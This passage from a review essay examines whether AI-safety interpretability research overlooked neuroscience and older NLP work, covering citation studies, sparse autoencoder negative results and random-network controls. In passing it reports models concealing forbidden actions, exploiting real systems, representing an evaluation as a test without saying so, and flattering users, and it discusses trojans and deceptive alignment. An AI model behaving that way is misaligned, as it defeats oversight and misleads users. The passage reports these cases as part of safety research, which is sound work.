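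In the survey, 60% of the people who did not work on interpretability said it had given them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Mosbach and colleagues also read some of the most influential papers on other topics and found that these papers cited interpretability findings but were not driven by them.

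The network is less reliable for papers from outside the two conferences, because a classifier guessed their topics. It did only moderately well across all topics (an F1 score of 0.61), though it was right 78% and 88% of the time in two checks on interpretability alone. People who care about interpretability were probably also more likely to answer the survey. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that newcomers overlooked this literature because it was obscure, since the two conferences were publishing 160 interpretability papers a year by 2023.

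### Two communities studying the same models

Some newcomers did overlook it, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, who explain why. In 2020, machine learning research still focused mostly on computer vision. Over three times as many papers that year at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, cited the leading vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Interpretability research in vision mostly used *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer, and researchers were losing confidence in them. Chris Olah chose the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the work on circuits from saliency maps, and that work was new within vision.

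In 2021 the circuits researchers, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned to language models, which language researchers had been studying in similar ways for about five years. The language researchers had held a yearly workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and ACL had given interpretability its own conference track in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the newcomers' goals and methods directly continued this work. Their culture differed because many of them had come from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, out of concern for AI safety.

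The two groups also published in different places. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many language researchers did not know this community existed, and the newcomers may have taken the researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Reading lists in popular beginners' guides often started with papers from 2021 or 2022, so someone who followed one could work for a year without encountering the older papers.

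When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, language researchers complained in public. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a co-author of the ROME paper, wrote that one new paper had ignored about five years of work on its topic, including direct precedents and better baselines. Yoav Artzi responded to another result by pointing to a similar example from 2014. These complaints show that experts recognised particular precedents, but not how common the problem was, because papers that cited earlier work well would not have drawn such complaints.

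The communities have since partly merged. Many language researchers now call their own work mechanistic, which Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute partly to the students and grants that the label attracts. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, and mechanistic workshops often invite established language researchers to speak. Language researchers are still more likely to use linguistics and formal language theory, while mechanistic researchers concentrate on circuits and tend to follow up Anthropic's latest publications.

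Researchers' choice of publication venue has been slower to change. Mechanistic researchers now submit to general machine learning conferences, but by 2024 most had not moved into the specialised interpretability tracks at natural language processing conferences. Neel Nanda had conceded this at the 2023 panel. ACL's preprint rules, since changed, had deterred some of them.

Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published interpretability research in language processing by 2019, so their history comes from members of one of the two groups. They also credit the newcomers for the field's popularity. They assign papers to groups by the lead authors' background and contacts, because the methods no longer distinguish the groups. For anyone who wants to count citations, this is a harder problem than the possible bias.

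### AI within neuroscience

Two studies examine the relationship between AI and neuroscience from the neuroscience side. In *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023) collected papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2019 and kept those with at least ten references and ten citations. Of these, 26,374 had an AI keyword in the title or abstract and 829,317 did not. For each year, they ranked the disciplines that each set of papers cited and compared the two rankings.

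The AI papers leaned towards computer science, physics, statistics and engineering, and the other papers towards biomedical and clinical fields. The rankings grew steadily more alike but were still quite different in 2019. However, Fontaine and colleagues found that scientists who published on AI had become more and more isolated from the rest of neuroscience since 1970. They compared the real network of co-authors with 100 shuffled versions, in which every scientist kept the same number of links but had random partners.

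Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, asked how far the ideas in these papers travel. A language model placed 855,691 papers on a flat map so that papers with similar titles and abstracts lie close together. If *N* papers cite a given paper, from distances $d_1$ to $d_N$ on the map, and the farthest paper of all is at distance $d_{max}$, the spread of its citations is

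$$\frac{1}{d_{max}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} d_j^2}$$

A paper's spread is near 0 if only its neighbours cite it and near 1 if all its citations come from the far side of the map. The spread of AI papers peaked in 1989, when neuroscientists were adopting backpropagation, and since the 1990s it has generally been smaller than that of other neuroscience papers. About 22.5% of the AI papers are in one small cluster on the mathematics of connectionist networks, and so many citations stay inside it that Fontaine compares it to an echo chamber.

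On average, the flat map preserves only about 11% of a paper's 100 nearest neighbours in the language model's original, more detailed space, although papers from the same subfield still tend to end up near one another. Both studies also leave out conference papers and preprints, where machine learning researchers publish most of their work. A neuroscience paper with an AI keyword may just use a classifier to diagnose epilepsy from brain recordings. The studies therefore measure the spread of AI through neuroscience, not whether people who study the internal workings of language models read neuroscience. They do suggest that methods can fail to spread even within one discipline, which makes it less surprising when they fail to spread between two.

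### Co-authors in AI safety and AI ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that 83.1% of coauthorship links stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. They associate safety with loss of control and catastrophic risk, and ethics with fairness and present harms. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences to 6,442 on either subject, then linked researchers who had written a paper together. The figure is easy to misapply because it measures coauthorship rather than citation.

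This measures co-authorship between those two groups, not citations, and it does not include neuroscience. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they regard citations as a noisy sign of engagement. Co-authorship is a much more demanding test, since a researcher can read and cite a field for years without writing a paper with anyone in it.

The division also looked weaker when Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, instead of authors who shared a paper, which lowered the figure from 83.1% to 71.2%. The author network includes only people with at least two papers, and 51% of them count as "mixed" because their papers contain keywords from both sides. The 83.1% must therefore depend a good deal on how one treats mixed authors' links. Shuffling the labels showed that chance alone would not produce the result. A few people connect the two sides, and removing the 400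 best-connected authors raised the figure to 90.7%.

### The missing count

Some authors have described the relation between mechanistic interpretability and neuroscience without counting citations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that early circuits work on image networks could be seen as repeating decades of research on how the visual areas of the monkey brain respond to contours. Individual reference lists are weak evidence of how often one field cites another. Hu and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which stimulating a monkey's visual cortex changed how the monkey categorised faces, while *Neuron Shapley* cites none of the earlier lesion work by Keinan's group. People tend to check such lists when they already suspect a precedent, so a collection of them is not a fair sample.

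A proper count would have to begin with a list of mechanistic interpretability papers, which the standard databases cannot supply. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science for the term and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Those numbers are far too low, because much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums that databases do not index, and many relevant papers do not use the term. The same search in PubMed, a medical database, overcounts because it returns mostly studies of disease mechanisms. Someone would have to assemble the list by hand from forum posts, company websites, preprints and conference papers, and extract references from posts that often give only links.

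The neuroscience half would be easier. The Transmitter's *What a bird's-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience* describes a 2026 project that sorted 500,000 papers into 175 clusters and measured how often the clusters cite one another. With a similar map, researchers could separate citations to work on lesions, decoding or population codes from passing mentions of Hubel and Wiesel.

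The raw total would mean little without a comparison to other machine learning papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mechanistic papers contain 20,000 references, 100 of them to neuroscience. If 2% of the references in other machine learning papers from the same years are to neuroscience, we would expect 400, so mechanistic researchers cite it a quarter as often as their colleagues. If the usual share is 0.25%, we would expect 50, so they cite it twice as often. The count should also cover neuroscientists' citations of machine learning, since they may overlook that field just as much. It should include chains of two citations as well, such as when *The Hydra Effect* cites Morcos and colleagues, who cite the neuroscience paper on neuron loss.

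It would also have to distinguish a citation that supplied a method from one mentioned in passing in an introduction. Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026), in *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, developed a way to do this for papers that combine language processing with social science. Annotators read the paragraph around each citation and recorded its purpose. The table gives the results for 950 citations, which the researchers sampled evenly across the papers' sections.

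| Purpose of the citation | From another discipline (%) | From the same discipline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of related work | 39 | 38 |
| Support for a claim | 24 | 16 |
| Use of a method or tool | 13 | 21 |
| Comparison or criticism | 8 | 14 |
| Basis for the paper's own idea or method | 11 | 8 |
| Definition of a term | 6 | 3 |

Citations to other disciplines more often supported a claim, while citations within the discipline more often supplied a ready-made tool. The annotators' agreement was only moderate, and the best automatic classifier scored 0.60, so anyone using this scheme on thousands of papers would need to check a sample by hand. If mechanistic researchers cite neuroscience in the same way, counting citations would overstate how many methods they took from it.

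Studying reinvention requires a narrower measure than even the best count of citations between two fields. One would list methods that exist in both fields, find the later papers that introduced or used each one, and record what share of them cite the earlier version. Someone other than the person checking the citations should draw up the list, so that well-known oversights aren't included just because they are well known.

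## What the separation cost safety research

Safety researchers lost something by working apart from older fields only if they repeated finished work, left out controls that others had already published, or spent years on an approach they would have avoided had they read more widely. A missing citation does no harm by itself, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Possible cost | Evidence that it occurred | What earlier reading would have had to change |
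|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Two groups produced the same technical result | The later group would have used the earlier result and moved on |
| Controls adopted late | A control that others had already published overturns a later finding | The researchers would have run the control and acted on the answer |
| Effort put into the wrong approach | A cheaper or older approach does the job better | The researchers would have chosen the other approach |

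The last column is the hardest to establish because we can't observe what researchers would have done if they had known the earlier work. The closest available evidence comes from researchers who did know it. The Redwood Research team knew Geiger's tests and still developed causal scrubbing, so in that case more reading would probably not have changed the outcome.

### Casper's charge and the replies

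Stephen Casper's objection to the word "polysemantic" was part of a broader charge, made in 2023, that the safety interpretability community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. A survey Casper co-wrote had 21 subsections on methods for studying the insides of networks, and safety researchers had done a significant part of the work in only four. Casper had often heard safety researchers advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much, and some used "traditional interpretability" as a slightly pejorative name for everyone else's work.

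One of Casper's examples was *program synthesis*, the automatic writing of programs from a description or from examples of what they should do. To reverse-engineer a network, a researcher has to guess what program it might be running and then test the guess. Causal scrubbing helps with the test, but Casper argued that coming up with the guess is much the same problem that program synthesis researchers have worked on for years, and their methods fail on large problems. Safety researchers had succeeded only on tasks so simple that a person could write the program by hand. Casper also pointed to existing methods that turn networks into decision trees or short programs, and thought some were ahead of the safety community on its own goals. Barez and colleagues see an older parallel in the 1990s, when researchers extracted finite-state machines, which step between a fixed number of states, from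 small recurrent networks.

Another example was the *trojan*, a weakness that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. Safety researchers worry about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training but has other goals that it would act on later. In an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast, Casper said that both kinds of model have triggers for bad behaviour that ordinary training and testing won't reveal. He thought that finding and fixing trojans was almost the same technical problem as finding and fixing deceptive alignment. But he said that many safety researchers understood the connection and were already doing excellent work on trojans, so this example is weak evidence that they had missed anything.

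Readers thought some of the parallels were too loose. One replied that deception is a fuzzier category than a trojan, because it depends on how we judge a model's reasoning and needn't make the model behave very differently. Another thought it possible but far from obvious that interpretability requires program synthesis, and found "reinventing" much too strong a word. This reader added that scientists have often solved toy problems first and then applied the resulting theories to real ones. Casper agreed that this can happen but said toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of work on circuits.

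Casper shows that the problems are similar, but not that anyone had already done the same work. Program synthesis researchers had no method for large networks that safety researchers could have adopted, though they could have offered a discouraging forecast.

A third reader defended the community more generally. This reader argued that the relevant literature is too large and messy for anyone to engage with all of it, and that published papers don't show the conversations through which ideas spread. The reader also thought that starting from scratch can help a field progress.

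Casper's most useful example was a warning about how some researchers look for circuits, which is by removing whatever a task doesn't seem to need. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues removed connections from networks with random weights, without adjusting any weight, until what remained performed a task. A circuit found by removal may likewise perform the task by itself even if the full network never used it that way. A researcher can check for this by running the same search on an untrained network.

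### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders are the best test of whether safety researchers put their effort into the wrong approach. Several teams put a lot of work into them after the two papers of autumn 2023. From early 2025, researchers compared them with methods that needed fewer resources, on tasks that might matter to people outside interpretability.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts and colleagues, tests how well methods detect a given concept in a language model's activations and how well they steer the model into writing about it. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any intervention on the activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

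That verdict may have been too harsh on steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and name sparse autoencoder features, and got close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. This suggests that the dictionaries contain useful directions that the original procedure missed. However, one attraction of sparse autoencoders was that they find features without labels, and someone who has labels can also use the simpler methods.

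In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on sparse autoencoder features in conditions where they should beat probes on raw activations. They tried small training sets, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The features did better on some datasets, but with enough datasets any method will do better on a few by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues then added sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary methods and found no consistent improvement. The features also seemed good at exposing misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well.

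In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers describe this as a pattern. They were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", but the improvement disappeared once they worked hard on a baseline. They say they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test, published as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect user requests for help with something harmful, including requests disguised with a *jailbreak*, text meant to get round a model's safeguards. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. They expected a probe limited to a few interpretable features to do better on the new examples, because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns.

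Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect on both sets. The best single feature did worse, even after the autoencoder was trained further on chat data. Probes with five or more features were almost perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks.

Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. They had used the autoencoders' features to discover that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and had removed these differences. Without that clean-up, the ordinary probe might have learned the formatting.

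Because of this and parallel work by others, the team deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. It speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in them, but expected them to remain useful in some situations.

Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, disputed what the probing experiment had tested. He argued that even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers than an ordinary probe, which has direct access to the labels. In his view, the negative result is evidence against the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, but only weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in particular. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the team had changed its priorities because several applications had failed and the method had known defects,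 such as missing features. The team member added that uses should have been easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped.

Marks had also become less confident in some earlier successes. One came from work he had taken part in, on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. Researchers reduced the bias by finding the gender-related features of a sparse autoencoder and switching them off. Later, deleting gendered words from the text turned out to work well too. Marks sees a result like this as a reason to doubt the value of interpretability in general, because the simple alternative doesn't look inside the model.

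### Controls with random weights and known features

Some doubts are about whether the features mean anything. Bricken and colleagues had already cast doubt on the automated interpretability score by using a random transformer as a control. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues compared random and trained transformers of several sizes and found similar scores. Even a random transformer's activations reflect its input text, so the score can't distinguish features of the text from features of the model's computation.

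*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. To see how this can happen, suppose activity varies in a plane and the true features point along its two axes. A dictionary with entries along the four diagonals can rebuild every point exactly, yet none of its entries is a true feature. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

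Researchers in the wider field of explainable AI had used random weights as a control since 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps hardly changed when they randomised a network's weights. Bricken and colleagues ran such a control in one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders for language models, so safety researchers did not adopt this control late. But other researchers kept using the interpretability score.

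Comparisons with strong baselines came late, more than a year after the method became popular. Hope for the new method, which Kantamneni and colleagues admit to, seems a more likely cause of the delay than ignorance of older fields. Safety researchers already knew the baselines that did best, which were prompting, linear probes and differences of means. Casper had listed probing among the few approaches the community concentrated on.

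### Whether earlier work had predicted the results

Some critics from outside the community called the negative results unsurprising. That is easier to say in hindsight, so it matters what researchers could have read in 2023.

The most obvious older literature, on sparse coding, would have encouraged researchers, because Olshausen and Field's results gave them reason to expect success. In this case, contact with neuroscience helped cause the investment.

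The disentanglement literature, which Casper recommended, contained a discouraging precedent. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models meant to give each factor in their data its own unit. They proved that no method can do this without labels unless it makes assumptions about the data and the model. They also found that models that separated the factors better did not need fewer examples to learn later tasks. Casper cited this paper in early 2023, months before the first papers on sparse autoencoders for language models.

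The proof doesn't rule out sparse autoencoders, because sparsity is the kind of extra assumption it calls for. The experimental finding is more relevant, since it suggested that neatly separated features might not help with practical tasks. A reader who took it seriously would have compared sparse autoencoders with simple baselines at once. This is the strongest argument that the separation held back safety research, but it assumes researchers would have given more weight to a result about small image models than to promising features in their own models.

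The connectionists failed to turn larger networks into readable lists of rules, which should caution anyone who hopes to describe a large model completely. Their failure is less relevant to someone who wants to find a few features for a particular purpose.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) gives a different explanation of what went wrong. Its author, Nick Cammarata, co-wrote the 2020 article that introduced superposition to many safety researchers, and now thinks the team misread its own evidence. The article's main example was a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata saw no other circuit like it, and no later part of the network reads the supposedly hidden information. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements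 to the design, with the same size and training data.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how one defines a single job and how many weak activations one counts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that interpretability originally aimed, in part, to anticipate behaviour in situations outside the training data. Explaining when a neuron usually fires may not be enough for that.

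If Cammarata is right, many researchers spent years untangling networks that were mostly not tangled. To discover this, they needed to replicate the original example and re-examine the neurons of newer networks, because no neglected paper had reported it. Cammarata's result also gives some support to Casper's complaint that safety researchers did too little work on networks designed to be interpretable, although the engineers who improved these designs were trying to make deep layers learn better.

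### Changed priorities and lasting uses

DeepMind's team has since changed direction more broadly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that would directly help make AI safe, with experiments to measure progress.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey attributes the change mostly to new needs. Anthropic's recent models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a person who reads what they do write may miss more. Models have also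 exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it did so. These reasons would hold even if every earlier choice of method had been right, so the change is only weak evidence that those choices were mistakes.

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders for exploration. DeepMind's team recommends them for tracking down unexplained failures and misleading patterns in data, and considers them promising for auditing models. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* called them a valuable tool and presented a new version that averages over a turn of conversation.

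Some of the people involved have extended the autoencoder by replacing its list of features with ordinary text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Other methods supported these findings. Kantamneni, one of the paper's three lead authors, had also led the negative study of sparse probing.

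This is roughly the kind of success that interpretability research had lacked. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, found no clear case in which the field had made AI safer. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem in its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, as far as is publicly known without analysing its internals. Potts did list gains outside safety, such as better language model designs that followed from the discovery of induction heads. Years of work on the wrong tool can thus produce skills and findings that are useful later, so not all of that time is wasted.

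### When less communication helps

After one reader told Casper that reinvention is valuable, Casper asked for the best argument for isolation. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had published a formal argument for isolation in 2007 and developed it in 2010.

In Zollman's models, researchers choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one whose rate is unknown. Each researcher uses whichever method currently looks better, sees the results of a few colleagues, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. If everyone gives up on the new method even though it is better, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups with fewer links between members took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better method.

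Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. If fewer people had heard of the 1954 study, someone might have kept looking for the bacteria.

A small invented example shows the effect. The old method works half the time. The new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, and the truth is 60%. Three researchers each start with odds of 2 to 1 that the new method is the better one, and each tries it ten times. Every success multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and every failure divides them by 1.5, so after *s* successes and *f* failures

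$$\text{odds} = 2 \times 1.5^{\,s-f}$$

A researcher abandons the new method if the odds fall below 1, which happens when failures outnumber successes by two or more. The table compares researchers who pool their results with those who see only their own, and also shows the calculation for 100 trials each.

| | All three abandon the better method | At least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trials each, pooled | 9.7% | 9.7% |
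| 10 trials each, kept apart | 0.5% | 42% |
| 100 trials each, pooled | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 100 trials each, kept apart | under 0.001% | 5% |

When each person runs ten trials, separation makes the whole group much less likely to abandon the better method. Individuals go wrong more often, but those who keep using the better method can persuade them later if some communication remains. When each person runs 100 trials, pooling results almost never leads the group to choose the worse method, and separation mainly leaves some people with a wrong belief that their colleagues could have corrected.

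Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found the same limit in 2017 when they reran Zollman's model over a wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*). Fewer links made groups more reliable only when the problem was especially hard, with few researchers, little data per round and a small difference between the methods. In most other conditions, more communication brought the group to the truth faster without making it less reliable.

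Interpretability might fall within the narrow range, because evaluations are noisy and competing methods often differ little. But researchers in the model can recognise a success, whereas researchers working on sparse autoencoders had no list of the true features to check their results against.

The safety community also had the wrong structure to benefit much from this separation. Zollman's argument favours many loosely linked groups that try different things, but Casper described the community as a small number of groups closely connected by personal relationships and a shared forum. Its members were cut off from other fields but in close contact with one another, so they could all turn to the same method at about the same time. The best case for a benefit from separation is *AxBench*, in which Potts and several coauthors from language research compared the new method with tools their own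 field had kept in use.

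## How methods and warnings crossed between fields

Some researchers have deliberately carried ideas between neuroscience and AI. They have told people who study AI models about a famous warning from brain imaging, written guides that match one field's tools to the other's, and moved from neuroscience to AI laboratories. AI systems that search the literature may now do part of this work, but they could also steer researchers towards already famous papers.

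### The dead salmon

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a type of analysis common at the time, they found voxels whose signal seemed to follow the photographs.

The cause was the number of tests. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If each test gives a false alarm one time in 1,000, about 130 voxels will seem active in a brain where nothing is happening. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, each voxel must pass a threshold of

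$$\frac{0.05}{130{,}000} \approx 0.0000004$$

or about one in 2.6 million. Statisticians had long known about such corrections, but Bennett and colleagues complained that investigators often left them out.

Andy Boyd of the University of Houston says that journal referees had trouble accepting the study's use of a dead fish. The study was eventually published and won a 2012 Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think. A Scientific American blogger wrote in *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* that the study had changed how researchers think about corrections in brain imaging.

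### A random network in place of the fish

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) applies the warning to AI. In place of the salmon, it uses a network with random weights, which has learned nothing for a method to find.

Their first example repeats the original mistake. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomised copy of BERT and looked for components of its activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. Without a correction for the number of components tested, some passed the usual 5% significance threshold. A correction would probably remove these correlations, but a harder problem would remain. A probe on a random network can do much better than guessing, because even a random network's activations reflect the words in its input.

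Méloux and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with many randomised ones. Let *T* be the probe's score on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ its scores on *B* randomised copies. The estimated probability of doing this well by chance is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised copies with } T_b \ge T}{B+1}$$

The test used 100 randomised copies of the network for each of three probing tasks. If 3 of the 100 copies match or beat the trained network, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04.

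| What the probe predicted | Model | Layers that beat a simple baseline | Layers that beat the randomised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All | None |
| A word's part of speech | BERT | All | Middle layers only |
| A place's latitude and longitude | Pythia-160M | All | Clearly so by the final layers |

In the test on places, only the layers after the word embeddings (the vectors a model first assigns to tokens) were randomised. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the final layer, and trained layers did better than random ones. The model therefore computes something about geography, but comparing it with guessing instead of with random layers would have made its layers' contribution look much larger.

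The test measures what the network's training has added, so a layer can fail it and still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

Méloux and colleagues cite probing studies from 2018 and 2019 that had already used random networks as a control, as Adebayo's group had for saliency maps, so the control did not come from brain imaging. Neuroscience supplied a memorable example and the precedent of a field that had to change its statistical practices. They also mention, as part of that history, a 2020 study in which research groups analysed the same brain data to answer the same question and got different results.

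### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues consider false alarms the easier part of the problem. They argue that the usual tests often can't single out one explanation, however much data researchers collect. Their example is a network in which units A and B each copy an on-off input *X*, and the output is on if either unit is on. A researcher tests a candidate circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking that the output stays correct. A alone passes this test, as do B alone and the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a choice between A and B, which are interchangeable.

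Researchers can instead set the input to 0 and force A to 1. The real network then outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B outputs 0 because it leaves A out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. Geiger's group used these interventions, called interchange interventions, to test algorithms. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

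As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. They would then report how much error remains in the best explanation, how much it varies between runs, whether rival explanations fit equally well, and how it compares with a suitable random network. Researchers could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers could see that choice. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them.

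Much of this is easy for AI researchers, who can shuffle labels or randomise part of a network without retraining it. Neuroscientists can't make a hundred copies of an animal's brain with its learning erased.

### Guides from one field to the other

Several papers try to transfer tools between the fields more systematically. The review by Barrett and colleagues covers transfers in both directions. One neuroscience result it presents as relevant to machine learning comes from a 2014 experiment in which animals controlled a device through electrodes in their brains. The activity of the recorded neurons normally stayed within a few shared patterns. When experimenters changed how the device translated activity into movement, the animals could learn the new rule only if it required combinations of those patterns. The patterns therefore constrained learning and were not just a convenient summary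 of the data. In the other direction, the review describes how researchers used layers of an image network to predict recordings from the visual system. Intermediate layers best predicted an intermediate visual area, and the top layers best predicted a later one.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He et al., 2024) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation to artificial networks. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. If a language model misleads a user, a researcher could ask what the deception achieves, whether the model represents the true answer before giving a false one, and which attention heads are involved. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, and a method suited to finding attention heads may be little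 help in working out what the deception achieves.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* has the broadest guide, a ten-row table that pairs neuroscience methods with their counterparts in mechanistic interpretability. It matches brain stimulation with ablation and patching, decoding with probes, sparse coding with sparse autoencoders, and RSA with CKA. Williams showed that same year that RSA and CKA are nearly equivalent. The table omits the Shapley value and information measures, and it does not distinguish methods that were borrowed from those that were reinvented.

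Patrick Mineault and his coauthors suspect that interpretability researchers may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights. They see the most room for further borrowing in connectomics, the study of wiring diagrams, and dynamical systems analysis, which studies how activity evolves over time. Dynamical systems analysis suits networks with loops better than transformers, which may explain why few interpretability researchers have used it.

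*A Path Already Walked* (2026), written for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, takes up the second idea. Network neuroscientists treat the brain as a graph of connected nodes. Over two decades, they have developed measures for such graphs and random graphs to compare them with, and have recorded ways the analysis goes wrong. The paper sets conditions that a graph of a transformer must meet before these tools can be meaningfully applied to it. It then proposes eight specific transfers, each with a criterion for deciding that it has failed. These proposals are more useful than a general analogy because later researchers can find out if one is wrong.

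Hu and colleagues import rules of inference. One rule is to distinguish what each part does from how the parts depend on one another, which they illustrate with a 2016 experiment on mice. During a short delay before a movement, activity on both sides of the motor cortex predicts which movement the mouse will make. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. Either side can therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone would not have shown this. An interpretability researcher could use the same design on two attention heads that seem to back each other up.

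None of the five papers tests what it proposes to borrow with new interpretability experiments. Barrett and colleagues review published results, including their own, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports simulations on other subjects. *A Path Already Walked* states that it includes no transformer experiments. Hu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that guides are enough. They note that research on image networks moved from studying selective single units to studying populations and running causal tests, much as neuroscience had, even though the neuroscience work was already published.

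### People who changed fields

The careers of David Barrett and Ari Morcos are a better-documented route between the fields. Both published neuroscience papers in 2016. Barrett's was on how networks compensate for lost neurons. Morcos's, written with Christopher Harvey, was among several suggesting that neurons without a clear preferred stimulus can carry a lot of information about a task. By 2018 both worked at DeepMind, where they ran the ablation study of selective units.

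They explain their reasoning in a review with Jakob Macke. They start with the neuroscience findings, ask how important clearly tuned neurons are, and turn to artificial networks because silencing single neurons is much easier there. Both the question and a measure, the selectivity index, crossed from neuroscience to machine learning and led to an experiment.

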